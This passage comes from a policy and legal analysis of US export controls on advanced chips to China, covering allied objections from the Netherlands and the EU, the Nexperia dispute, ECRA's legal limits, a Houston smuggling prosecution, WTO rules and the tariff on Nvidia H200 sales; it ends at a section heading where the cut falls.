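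The bill goes much further than the 2023 deal. It would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China, while the Dutch now restrict only some (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). It would also restrict servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies maintain equipment in Chinese chip plants, including models they can no longer sell there. CNAS cites experts who think China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without this maintenance.

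The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix own chip plants in China, and the bill would let suppliers keep serving plants there that American or allied companies control. South Korea may therefore have less reason than the Netherlands to oppose the bill.

CNAS supports the bill and accepts that it will anger allies. It argues that relations have survived larger shocks, and that Chinese engineers learn from servicing visits how to build their own machines. But it says that Washington should tighten its own chip controls if it wants allies to cooperate willingly. Just Security's *Trump’s Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* agrees that equipment is the best thing to control, partly because nobody can smuggle a lithography machine. However, it rejects threatening allies, writing that the answer "isn't 'join us or else.'"

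The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill for months. By late June its ministers had made two trips to Washington in a short time, according to *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026). In November the foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times that cites Reuters.

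Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden sided with the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. Germany has its own stake because ASML buys key parts from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination on an equal footing, and the EU says it shares Washington's security aim, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026).

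Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and had "no leakage" (Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026)). That doesn't address the main objection of the bill's sponsors, which is to sales and servicing that Dutch and Japanese rules allow.

### What the Dutch objections reveal

The Dutch dislike the MATCH Act more than anything BIS has done since 2025, which suggests that fear of an American reversal is not their main obstacle to adopting controls. ChinaTalk points out that no future president acting alone could undo the act's restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. An ally worried about being the last one enforcing a control should prefer such a law to a BIS rule that the White House can drop during trade talks.

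Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, gave other reasons when he answered Hoogeveen in May. He said that every country is responsible for its own export-control law, and that such broad measures could reduce chip companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade less predictable. Dutch policy follows an EU regulation under which officials judge each application on its merits, whatever the destination, so a presumption of denial aimed at China would depart from that policy. He repeated most of this in June (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026)). Neither set of answers mentions the H200 or the risk that Washington will trade away a control.

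Diplomats rarely accuse a protector of bad faith in public, so their silence is weak evidence. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch minister, refused to describe his talks with other governments because they were confidential. But in late November he told parliament that if Congress passed the chip curbs bill, the Netherlands would ask the administration not to enforce it, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. He was counting on the same flexibility that is supposed to make American controls unattractive to allies, because a government that dislikes a control benefits if Washington might not apply it.

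The Dutch have not dropped their existing controls in response to American bargaining. In May, five months after Trump approved H200 sales, Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology and had adopted national and multilateral controls for that reason. This counts against the strongest form of the argument, that allies will abandon their controls once Washington starts trading away its own.

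It is harder to judge whether allies will adopt new controls, because the administration has largely stopped asking them to. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that BIS has lost experts who negotiated earlier deals, sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments, and restricted travel to meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on dual-use goods. The Netherlands adopted national controls in 2023, so the paper goes too far when it says that the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose controls outside the Wassenaar list. But both governments prefer to act with others, and a weakened BIS would struggle to organise joint controls even if everyone trusted it.

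### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia shows how exposed an ally can be when Washington and Beijing are bargaining. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, appliances and telecoms equipment. It produces most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut, package and test the chips. Wingtech, a Chinese company, has held a majority stake in Nexperia since 2019. Because Wingtech was on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would have extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

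In December 2025 Vincent Karremans, then economy minister, sent parliament a timeline of the dispute (Karremans (2025), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*). The table below adds the dates of the American rule to that timeline.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September | The ministry received the first reports that Nexperia was improperly moving money, technology and know-how to a foreign company that its chief executive controlled. |
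| 25 September | Karremans decided in principle to intervene. |
| 30 September | He issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. BIS published the Affiliates Rule. |
| 2 October | An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive at the request of other Nexperia directors. |
| 4 October | China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. |
| 1 November | A White House fact sheet revealed that the American and Chinese governments had discussed restoring supplies of Nexperia chips. |
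| 10 November | The one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule began. |
| 19 November | Karremans suspended his order. |

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the Dutch took back control of Nexperia partly because of American pressure over the Affiliates Rule. The Dutch government gives a different reason and disputes that it took control. According to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter from Karremans, the order let the minister block decisions that threatened production or know-how in Europe, while normal production continued. Karremans feared that the chief executive would shut or shrink the European sites once he had moved enough abroad.

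The reports about the chief executive arrived twelve days before BIS published its rule, which fits the Dutch account but doesn't rule out American influence. The Dutch had discussed Nexperia with the United States and other governments for years, and had talked to the company since late 2023 about how to ease security concerns. On the day of the order, they informed Washington specifically because of the Affiliates Rule. The chief executive's conduct probably prompted the order, against a background of American concern.

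China quickly required Nexperia's Chinese sites to obtain licences to supply their customers, and delays stopped production at some companies, including Honda plants in Mexico. Karremans had expected the order to be sensitive in Beijing, and he told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (2025) that China was reacting to it. Beijing was therefore punishing a Dutch decision, and probably not the Affiliates Rule.

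Relief came partly through the American truce with China. Karremans was also negotiating with Beijing, but Washington and Beijing announced the arrangement for resuming exports. He suspended the order to help the talks, after China appeared to be granting licences in practice. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the Chinese measures a show of goodwill.

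Nexperia is thus a poor example of an ally left to enforce a control that Washington has traded away, because the Dutch had not copied an American control and American bargaining seems to have helped them. If CSIS is right about the pressure, though, the Netherlands acted partly because of a rule that Washington suspended six weeks later, and suffered the retaliation in between. Either way, Dutch officials learned that China could halt car factories within weeks, and that Washington and Beijing might settle the matter between themselves.

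### China's restrictions on Japan

Japan had a similar experience in January 2026, when China imposed export controls against it. China was responding to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, not punishing Japan for aligning with US controls on chip equipment. But the restrictions show how much China can harm a country whose help Washington wants in enforcing its controls, and the truce between Washington and Beijing did not prevent them.

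CSIS reports that in the first two months Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43%, and rare-earth shipments by 78%. It attributes the figures to "public data" without naming the dataset, the products or the comparison period, or saying whether the falls are in weight or value. These details matter because rare-earth shipments vary widely from month to month, and a comparison with the previous two months would partly reflect Chinese factories closing for the Lunar New Year. Japanese buyers may also have stocked up beforehand. These effects probably don't explain all of a 78% fall, but the exact number deserves little weight.

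China has also prepared to punish companies that obey American rules. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June about a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. Beijing plans to list foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws. If Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to ASML, the company might have to choose between American technology and its remaining Chinese business. The old form of pressure therefore puts more at risk for the ally, which may resist harder or may align sooner to get credit for making its own decision.

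### Is bargaining to blame?

Nobody has isolated the effect of bargaining on allied cooperation. The Dutch went from adopting controls in 2023 to fighting them in 2026, but much else changed in between. The United States imposed steep tariffs on European goods, and its president repeatedly threatened to invade the territory of a NATO ally. China showed with Nexperia and Japan how it might retaliate. The MATCH Act requires more than the 2023 deal did and sets a deadline. Any of these could explain the Dutch resistance, even if the H20 and H200 decisions played no part.

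A fairer test would be for Washington to ask an ally, through diplomats instead of Congress, for a modest control similar to one it obtained before 2025. If the ally refused and cited the chip sales, or demanded a guarantee that Washington would keep its own control, that would suggest Washington's bargaining had made the ally less willing to cooperate, whereas a refusal that cited tariffs or sovereignty would not.

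The G20 summit in Miami later in December may offer a less tidy example. Jetten plans to raise the MATCH Act with the Americans there, and Trump expects to meet Xi. China has also criticised the bill, so both visitors would like Trump to stop it or leave it unenforced. If Trump promised Xi this in return for a trade concession, the Dutch would get what they have lobbied for, but they would also have good reason to doubt the next American official who told them that equipment controls were purely about security.

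## Does bargaining weaken the controls' legal basis?

An ally that doubts Washington's security reasons can refuse to copy its controls, but an American exporter with the same doubts has to persuade a court or Congress. Because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) ties controls to security and foreign policy, officials who restrict a product only to gain leverage in trade talks may be breaking the law. Even if the restriction is legal, government lawyers may find it harder to defend once a cabinet secretary has called it a bargaining chip, and members of Congress may not believe the next security reason they hear.

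Washington's bargaining over a chip control is unlikely to lead a court to strike it down. The political damage is easier to see, and the president's dealmaking has already complicated a criminal prosecution in Houston.

### What the law allows

Congress opened ECRA with a statement of policy, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Officials may use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only to the extent necessary. They may restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm American security, or restrict goods to further American foreign policy "significantly" or meet international obligations. The statement also lists more specific purposes, from stopping the spread of weapons to strengthening the American defence industry.

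Congress also wanted officials to limit unilateral controls to protecting specific interests, and to run a transparent and predictable system. It wrote that American companies need to be competitive in global markets, and that one country's controls work less well when buyers can get the same goods elsewhere. ECRA also bans fees for licence applications, which raises a separate question about Washington's share of chip revenue.

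Except where the defence industry is concerned, ECRA treats economic effects mainly as a reason not to restrict something, so lifting a control is easier to justify than imposing one. If a control leads China to withhold magnets and American car factories close, officials may decide that the control does too much economic harm. ECRA also requires the Commerce Department to assess whether a foreign product is good enough and available in large enough quantities to make an American control ineffective. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this kind of argument when he claimed that Huawei already had an equivalent to the H20, although Huawei would also have to make enough of them to meet the second condition.

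The policy statement does not give similar support to a control that officials impose so that they can later lift it in exchange for concessions. Controls are therefore most open to legal challenge when they address the least security risk. Washington could safely let ethane sales to China resume, but for the same reason it had little legal ground for stopping them. By contrast, BIS had strong security reasons to restrict the H20 and H200. Critics complain that it now restricts them too little, which is much harder to challenge in court.

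### Is leverage a kind of foreign policy?

The government's best answer is that negotiating with China is foreign policy. ECRA names human rights and democracy as parts of foreign policy, but the word "including" before them leaves the list open. The government can also cite ECRA's purpose of strengthening the defence industry when it bargains for magnets, which American weapons makers need, but not when it bargains for soybeans.

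Opponents can answer that a control must be necessary and must significantly further foreign policy, and that human rights and democracy are a different sort of aim from a better trade deal. If "foreign policy" covers anything the US government might demand of another government, the other purposes in the list hardly limit officials. Courts have some reason to avoid that reading, because the Constitution requires Congress to give agencies a guiding principle when it hands them power, although judges almost never strike down a law for lacking one.

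The history of the law also helps the opponents. ECRA replaced most of the Export Administration Act of 1979. The older act made it American policy to use export controls to get foreign governments to lift supply restrictions that caused a serious shortage in the United States or aimed to influence American foreign policy. That very nearly describes the 2025 bargain over rare earths. In 2018 Congress kept the older act's security and foreign-policy aims in similar words but left this one out. A challenger could argue that Congress had withdrawn the power, while the government could reply that Congress saw no need to repeat something "foreign policy" already covered.

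The policy statement ends with the sentence most useful to a challenger, which says officials may use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" that Congress had listed. Taken literally, this would forbid almost every control, since one objective is to help American and NATO forces work together, and few chip controls do that. It makes more sense to require that a control be consistent with the objectives as a whole. A control that is imposed and lifted as negotiations change hardly suits a predictable system, but judges would struggle to enforce a standard as vague as predictability.

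A control that Washington imposes to restore its weapons makers' supply of minerals probably fits within ECRA, but one it imposes to sell soybeans probably does not. The Busan truce covered both minerals and soybeans, so it would be hard to tell which of them a particular control was for.

### What officials said the controls were for

A government can believe that a sale carries a real risk and still allow it in return for magnets that keep factories open. Trading a control therefore does not prove that Washington never believed its own security reason, as those who call that reason a pretext (the legal term for a false official reason) argue. What officials said about why they imposed the control is better evidence than the trade itself.

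On 9 June 2025, as the London talks began, a senior official said that the United States was willing to lift controls on certain chips if China approved exports of rare earths and other minerals. Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* reports that Bessent told a Senate subcommittee two days later that there was no such exchange. When a senator asked whether the administration planned to give China more access to advanced chips, Bessent said it had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20.

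On 11 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick boasted on CNBC that the United States could annoy China back. The next day, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had approved any controls to give the administration leverage in the trade talks. Kessler said no, and that BIS imposed controls after "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests".

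In mid-July Lutnick and Bessent both described the H20 as part of the bargain over magnets. On 27 July Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that these remarks contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They also argued that if Huawei really had an equivalent chip, the administration had misled Congress about the H20 either in April or in July.

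The officials' statements only partly contradict each other. Kessler was describing why BIS imposes controls, while Lutnick and Bessent were explaining why Washington had relaxed one. BIS could have restricted the H20 for security reasons in April, and negotiators could have traded the restriction away afterwards. Officials could also have honestly changed their minds about the chip over those three months.

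Kessler's denial is harder to reconcile with the curbs on ethane and chip-design software, which BIS had imposed only weeks before he testified and Washington had just agreed to trade away. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi mentioned neither product, although both would have been better evidence of pretext than the H20.

The table sets the government's best legal argument for each of the main decisions beside the most awkward fact.

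| Decision | Best argument that it was lawful | Most awkward fact |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the H20, April 2025 | The chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. | Bessent later called it a negotiating chip. |
| Restricting ethane and design software, May 2025 | BIS cited a military risk, and American weapons makers needed magnets. | Washington dropped the curbs within six weeks, without announcing that the risk had passed. |
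| Promising H20 licences, July 2025 | Huawei had an equivalent, and sales would keep Chinese developers using American technology. | Lutnick said the chip was part of the magnets deal. |
| Suspending the Affiliates Rule, November 2025 | Chinese countermeasures threatened the American economy. | The suspension ends with the trade truce, whatever the listed companies' subsidiaries do. |
| Reviewing H200 sales case by case, January 2026 | Exporters must screen out military users. | Trump cited the government's share of the revenue. |

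Meeks and Krishnamoorthi also objected to how the administration reached its decision. They cited a New York Times report that Trump had decided to release the H20 by the end of an hour-long meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, and inferred that he had not consulted his cabinet. ECRA requires the commerce secretary to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and agencies must take part in licensing decisions. But Congress gave the basic power to control exports to the president himself, and the agencies could still review the licences after he announced his decision. The complaint gives Congress good reason to ask questions, but a judge would probably not block the sales because of it.

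### Why courts are unlikely to intervene

The government sometimes loses in court because its stated reason for a decision is a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to let the Commerce Department add a citizenship question to the census, finding that the department's stated reason was contrived. The Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets judges examine an agency's records and set aside arbitrary decisions.

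Congress exempted most decisions under ECRA from that law. Section 4821 removes the usual requirement to ask for public comment first, so BIS could bring its November 2026 rule into force the day it was published. The same section removes ordinary judicial review. Civil penalties are an exception, and the accused company gets a formal hearing. But a company that wants BIS to drop a control can't use the law the court applied in the census case.

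A company can still argue that an official has acted *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers Congress granted. Two July 2022 rulings from the federal appeals court in Washington show how hard it is to win that argument. Writing for the court, Judge Millett (2022) rejected FedEx's challenge to the way the Commerce Department held carriers responsible for their customers' illegal exports. Eleven days later, Judge Katsas (2022) applied the same standard to the Entity List in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd., et al. v. Gina Raimondo*.

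Under that standard, a challenger must show that the agency plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the law. An ordinary misreading of the law is not enough. An earlier panel of the court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in American football, and the Supreme Court repeated the comparison in 2025.

Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. BIS put it on the Entity List in July 2020, accusing it of using forced labour, which it denies. The company pointed out that Congress had told the Commerce Department to list foreigners who threaten the United States under one part of the policy statement, which covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different part, so Changji argued that BIS could not list a company for violating them.

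Katsas answered that Congress had also let the department take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out ECRA, unless another law forbids it. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's purposes, and Congress had not prohibited listing companies for that reason. Changji argued that Congress had ruled out other grounds for listing by naming some. Katsas, quoting an earlier decision, called this kind of inference a "feeble helper" in cases about agencies and said it was even weaker in an *ultra vires* case.

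The government could use the same defense for a control it had imposed for leverage. ECRA does not expressly forbid leverage, and a judge who followed Katsas would be reluctant to infer a ban from leverage's absence from the statute. This reasoning also weakens the argument from the 1979 act, which depends on such an inference.

A challenger still has some arguments after this ruling. Congress named human rights in ECRA, but not trade advantage. The court decided only whether Changji's chance of winning was high enough to justify an immediate order, and appeals courts elsewhere need not follow it. Katsas also did not discuss the sentence that limits officials to furthering all of the law's objectives, which at least reads like a prohibition.

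Judges also defer to the government on security and foreign affairs, which Katsas treated as an obstacle beyond the strict standard. This deference helps the government whether it calls a control a security measure or a diplomatic one, so changing the justification may do little harm to its case. A judge might be less willing to defer to a security assessment that a cabinet secretary has publicly contradicted, but that argument is untested. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in ordinary cases. That ruling gives challengers to export controls limited help, because the *ultra vires* standard was already harder to meet than the one the Court abandoned.

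A challenger would have more grounds to contest the Affiliates Rule, because it reached companies in friendly countries. American courts try to read unclear laws so that they do not conflict with international law. Under international law, a state may regulate foreigners abroad to protect its security, but has much less right to do so for commercial advantage. A challenger could cite Washington's suspension of the rule as part of a trade truce as evidence that its purpose was commercial.

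A challenger could also say that the rule was poorly designed for stopping listed companies from getting goods through subsidiaries, because it would have covered a firm in which fifty listed companies each held 1% but not one in which a single listed company held 49%. The government could reply that exporters need a line they can check, and that American financial sanctions have long used a similar 50% threshold. Congress also plainly meant ECRA to apply to foreigners, so international law could help the challenger only if a court found the limits of that power unclear.

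A company can sue only if it has standing, meaning it has suffered a concrete harm that a court can remedy. An exporter whose sales BIS has blocked has standing. But when BIS relaxes a control, critics fear a stronger Chinese military, which would harm all Americans, and federal courts do not usually hear complaints about harms that everyone shares. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over such decisions either. Critics of the H20 and H200 sales therefore have almost no way to challenge them in court.

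Even companies with standing have little reason to sue. The appeals court ruled on Changji's listing two years after BIS made it, and then only on a preliminary question. The ethane and software curbs and the Affiliates Rule each lasted about six weeks or less. With controls this brief, there would probably be nothing left to decide by the time a judge was ready to rule. Exporters also depend on BIS for licences, so they may not want to fight it in court.

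### The Houston smuggling case

People prosecuted for breaking a control don't face these obstacles, because they are already in court and prosecutors must give them certain evidence that might help their defence.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China. One man, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty. Two others, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate ECRA, and Gong up to 10 for conspiring to smuggle goods, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

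Hours later, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Lawyers for one of the defendants argued that records of the president's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove their client innocent. In early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House material on the policy, as Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports. He had indicated he would dismiss the case if they did not produce it.

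Hoyt reasoned that prosecutors had to look for any presidential policy, published or not, that affected enforcement of the law. He counted the White House as part of the prosecution, writing of the president and the Justice Department that "together they represent the arm or branch of the government that prosecutes". The defence had made a narrower argument, that Trump controlled this Justice Department so tightly that the duty to disclose covered his actions too. Prosecutors asked Hoyt to reconsider and said that the president's communications were privileged.

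The judge withdrew his demand for the White House records on 15 June, the day the trial had been due to start. In one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, he accepted that prosecutors had met their obligations without the records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He did not set a new trial date at the time. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described the Houston charges as allegations and reported no verdict.

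The president's announcement is a weak defence to the charges. Prosecutors say the men shipped the chips without licences in 2025, when BIS still presumed it would refuse H200 sales. Even under the 2026 policy exporters need a licence, and Trump never offered to let anyone sell H100s without one. To win a criminal conviction under ECRA, prosecutors must prove that a defendant acted "willfully", which generally means that he knew he was breaking the law. What Trump privately told Nvidia is not evidence of a defendant's knowledge unless the defendant had heard about it. Prosecutors also allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that did not exist. If they can prove it, jurors may conclude that the people involved knew the shipments were illegal.

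Still, the case shows how bargaining can make a lawful control harder to enforce. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national-security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls". Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors might have to call a Commerce Department licensing officer to tell the jury that Trump's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time. She also thought the administration had caused its own disclosure problem by directing the Justice Department so publicly. Other defendants can make the same request, and another judge may not change his mind.

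### The World Trade Organization's security exception

Foreign governments can't easily challenge the controls in American courts, but China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022, two months after the first broad chip controls and long before Washington bargained over them. China argued that the controls broke the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which forbids most limits on exports and most discrimination between members. Washington relied on the agreement's security exception, Article XXI, and said that each country decides for itself when the exception applies. China expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but the dispute had not gone to a panel when Jaffe analysed it in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026).

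Under Article XXI, a member may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances. These include trade that supplies a military establishment and a time of war or "other emergency in international relations". WTO panels have rejected the American view that they cannot review a member's decision to use the exception. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on goods from Ukraine, the panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It left the choice of measure largely to Russia but required good faith, and warned members not to relabel trade interests as security interests.

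Another panel applied the good-faith test more strictly in 2020. Saudi Arabia had prevented a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers to protect its rights, and had refused to prosecute a Saudi company that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes on a large scale. The panel accepted that cutting off contact with Qataris could plausibly protect Saudi security, but it could not see how tolerating piracy would, so it did not excuse the refusal to prosecute.

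If China pursued its case, it could now cite the 2025 deals as evidence of bad faith. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for economic concessions, which looks a lot like treating a trade interest as a security interest. But the panel in the Saudi case asked only that a measure be a plausible way to protect security. Controls on advanced chips easily pass that test, whatever Washington later accepted for relaxing some of them. The Affiliates Rule would probably pass too, since listed companies can buy through subsidiaries. The ethane curbs, which have since been lifted, might well have failed.

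Washington would have more trouble showing that it acted in an emergency. Jaffe notes that the United States lost a series of cases over tariffs on steel and aluminium and over labels on goods from Hong Kong because panels found that it had not proved an emergency. A panel would probably judge the emergency by conditions when Washington adopted each control, but the friendly summits of 2026 would not help its case for later measures.

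Washington could argue instead that the controls stop goods from reaching a military establishment. Czechoslovakia objected to that kind of argument in 1949, when the United States restricted exports to it, saying that if anything with "war potential" counted, the exception would cover much of peacetime industry. The other members rejected its complaint. BIS's current terms for the H200 fit the exception better than the near-total ban they replaced, because they let commercial buyers apply but aim to keep out military ones.

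Legal scholars disagree about how strong China's case is. Jaffe thinks early GATT history supports a powerful security exception, but he calls the outcome "a surprisingly close call", partly because no panel has ruled on whether security export controls are legal. Iryna Bogdanova in 2021 and Tao Du and Ziwen Ye in 2023 had already suggested that such controls might breach GATT's basic rules, although Jaffe finds their analysis brief.

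A ruling against Washington would have little direct effect. Washington could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States blocks appointments, so the case would remain unresolved. China also has reason not to press too hard for a strict test of national security claims, since it made such a claim when it restricted rare earths. A ruling could still matter to European governments, which would have to explain to voters why they were helping to enforce controls that a panel had called a disguised trade measure.

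### Congress as a check

Because courts can review so little, most of the oversight falls to Congress, which depends on honest explanations. The same section of ECRA that keeps most cases out of court requires the president to notify a Senate and a House committee before changing the export regulations and to explain the "intent and rationale". This requirement applied to the Affiliates Rule and the new H200 policy. It does not cover letters to individual companies, so BIS could use them to restrict the H20, ethane and design software without first explaining why to Congress.

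Under the U.S. Code, the department must also give a committee licensing information if the committee's chairman or senior minority member requests it. Meeks could therefore see licence applications for the H20 without Republican support, although he could not publish confidential ones unless the full committee agreed. He might learn from them whether BIS had reassessed the chip's military risk before allowing sales, which would be better evidence than Lutnick's statements on television.

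The two Democrats told Lutnick in their letter that they "no longer have confidence" that the administration was following the process Congress had set. The letter had no legal force, and they had an obvious interest in embarrassing a Republican president. But Republicans have objected too. John Moolenaar criticised the H20 decision, and Tim Scott has agreed to attach the ban on Blackwell-class chip sales to the defence bill. That ban would bind the president regardless of what he agreed with Xi.

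## May the government take a share of revenue for allowing chip exports?

Washington asked Beijing for concessions in the deals over magnets and soybeans. It also asked Nvidia for money in return for allowing sales of the H20 and H200. A payment from the exporter gets nothing from China and may even reduce Washington's leverage, because Beijing has less reason to make concessions for chips that Nvidia is already paying for permission to sell in China.

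Taking a share of chip export revenue raises legal problems. Congress has banned fees on export licence applications, and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. The first charge, 15% of H20 revenue, had almost no legal basis, and Nvidia never paid it. The second, a 25% tariff that covers the H200, is easier to defend but still open to serious challenge, though the companies best placed to challenge it would rather pay and keep selling.

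### From a 15% share to a 25% tariff

In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could have licences to sell its H20 chip in China if it gave the government 15% of the revenue. AMD, its main American rival, agreed to similar terms. Trump said he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something" (Dong 2026, *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*).

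Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators on 2 December 2026 that the administration had expected a 15% share of revenue but that Nvidia had paid nothing. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap* (Bardella, 2026) cites the transcript, in which Teter said the company believed that both ECRA and the Constitution barred export fees. Nvidia reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under those licences, so the government's share would have been only about $9 million.

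Trump asked for a larger share of revenue when he approved H200 sales to China in December 2025. Huang told lawmakers that Trump had started at 50%, that he himself had suggested 15%, and that he accepted when Trump settled on 25% (Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Teter said that Trump had asked how different percentages would affect sales.

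This time the administration used a tariff law to collect the money. On 14 January 2026, the day before BIS eased its licensing policy for the H200, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. He exempted chips for American data centres, research, startups, public agencies and most other domestic uses. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) that it was unclear whether any chip that stayed in the United States would incur the tariff.

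A Taiwanese-made H200 bound for China would not normally enter the United States, but BIS's new policy covers only exports from there. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a request to ship directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

Suppose an H200 is worth $30,000. BIS approves the licence without charging a fee. The chip flies from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer declares its value and owes customs $7,500. After an independent laboratory checks its performance, the chip leaves for China with no further US charge. If Chinese customs refuses the chip, the US duty has already come due.

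| Route of a $30,000 H200 | BIS's licensing policy | American tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to an American data centre | No China licence needed | None |
| Taiwan to China directly | Presumption of denial | None |
| Taiwan to China through an American laboratory | Case-by-case review | $7,500 |
| American factory to China | Case-by-case review | None |

If the Chinese customer still pays $30,000, Nvidia is left with $22,500 before its other costs. If Nvidia adds the whole duty to the price, the customer pays $37,500 and the government gets a fifth of that. Dong notes that Nvidia has said it might not be able to pass on "all or any" of the earlier 15% charge.

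The government may have collected several hundred million dollars. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales for the quarter to 25 October. If these were all H200s declared at their sale price, the tariff on them would be $600 million. Taylor (2026) puts the total at up to $1 billion in a critic's newsletter, *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal*, and complains that the administration has never accounted for it. A total above $600 million is possible because the duty is due when chips enter the country, which may be before Nvidia records a sale.

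Washington had approved far more sales than that. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public licence records covering nearly 580,000 H200s. At $7,500 each, those would have brought in $4.35 billion. But the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Its larger total includes other Nvidia and AMD chips.

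### ECRA's ban on fees

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Dong argues that a percentage of sales is plainly a fee, and that the administration has merely moved payment from BIS to customs. The Congressional Research Service adds that the phrase "in connection with" arguably bars the government from using a second law to charge for a licence granted under the first.

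The government can reply that a company pays nothing to apply and owes nothing unless its application succeeds and it imports a chip. The tariff also doesn't match the licences exactly, because it might apply to some chips that stay in the country and would not apply to American-made chips sold to China. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no court decision interpreting the ban.

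The fee ban could help a challenger meet the strict standard under which FedEx and Changji lost. Dong points out that neither company could name a specific prohibition that officials had broken, whereas "no fee may be charged" is a very clear one. That would probably have been enough to meet the standard in a challenge to the 15% charge. A judge might decide, however, that the meaning of "in connection with" is debatable and that the tariff therefore doesn't plainly violate the ban.

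Representative Gregory Meeks said after the interview of Nvidia's counsel, Teter, that Teter had considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal and that Nvidia had used a workaround for the H200 (EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026)). Avoiding a legal ban is not in itself illegal, but the workaround still needs a valid legal basis.

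### The tariff power after *Learning Resources*

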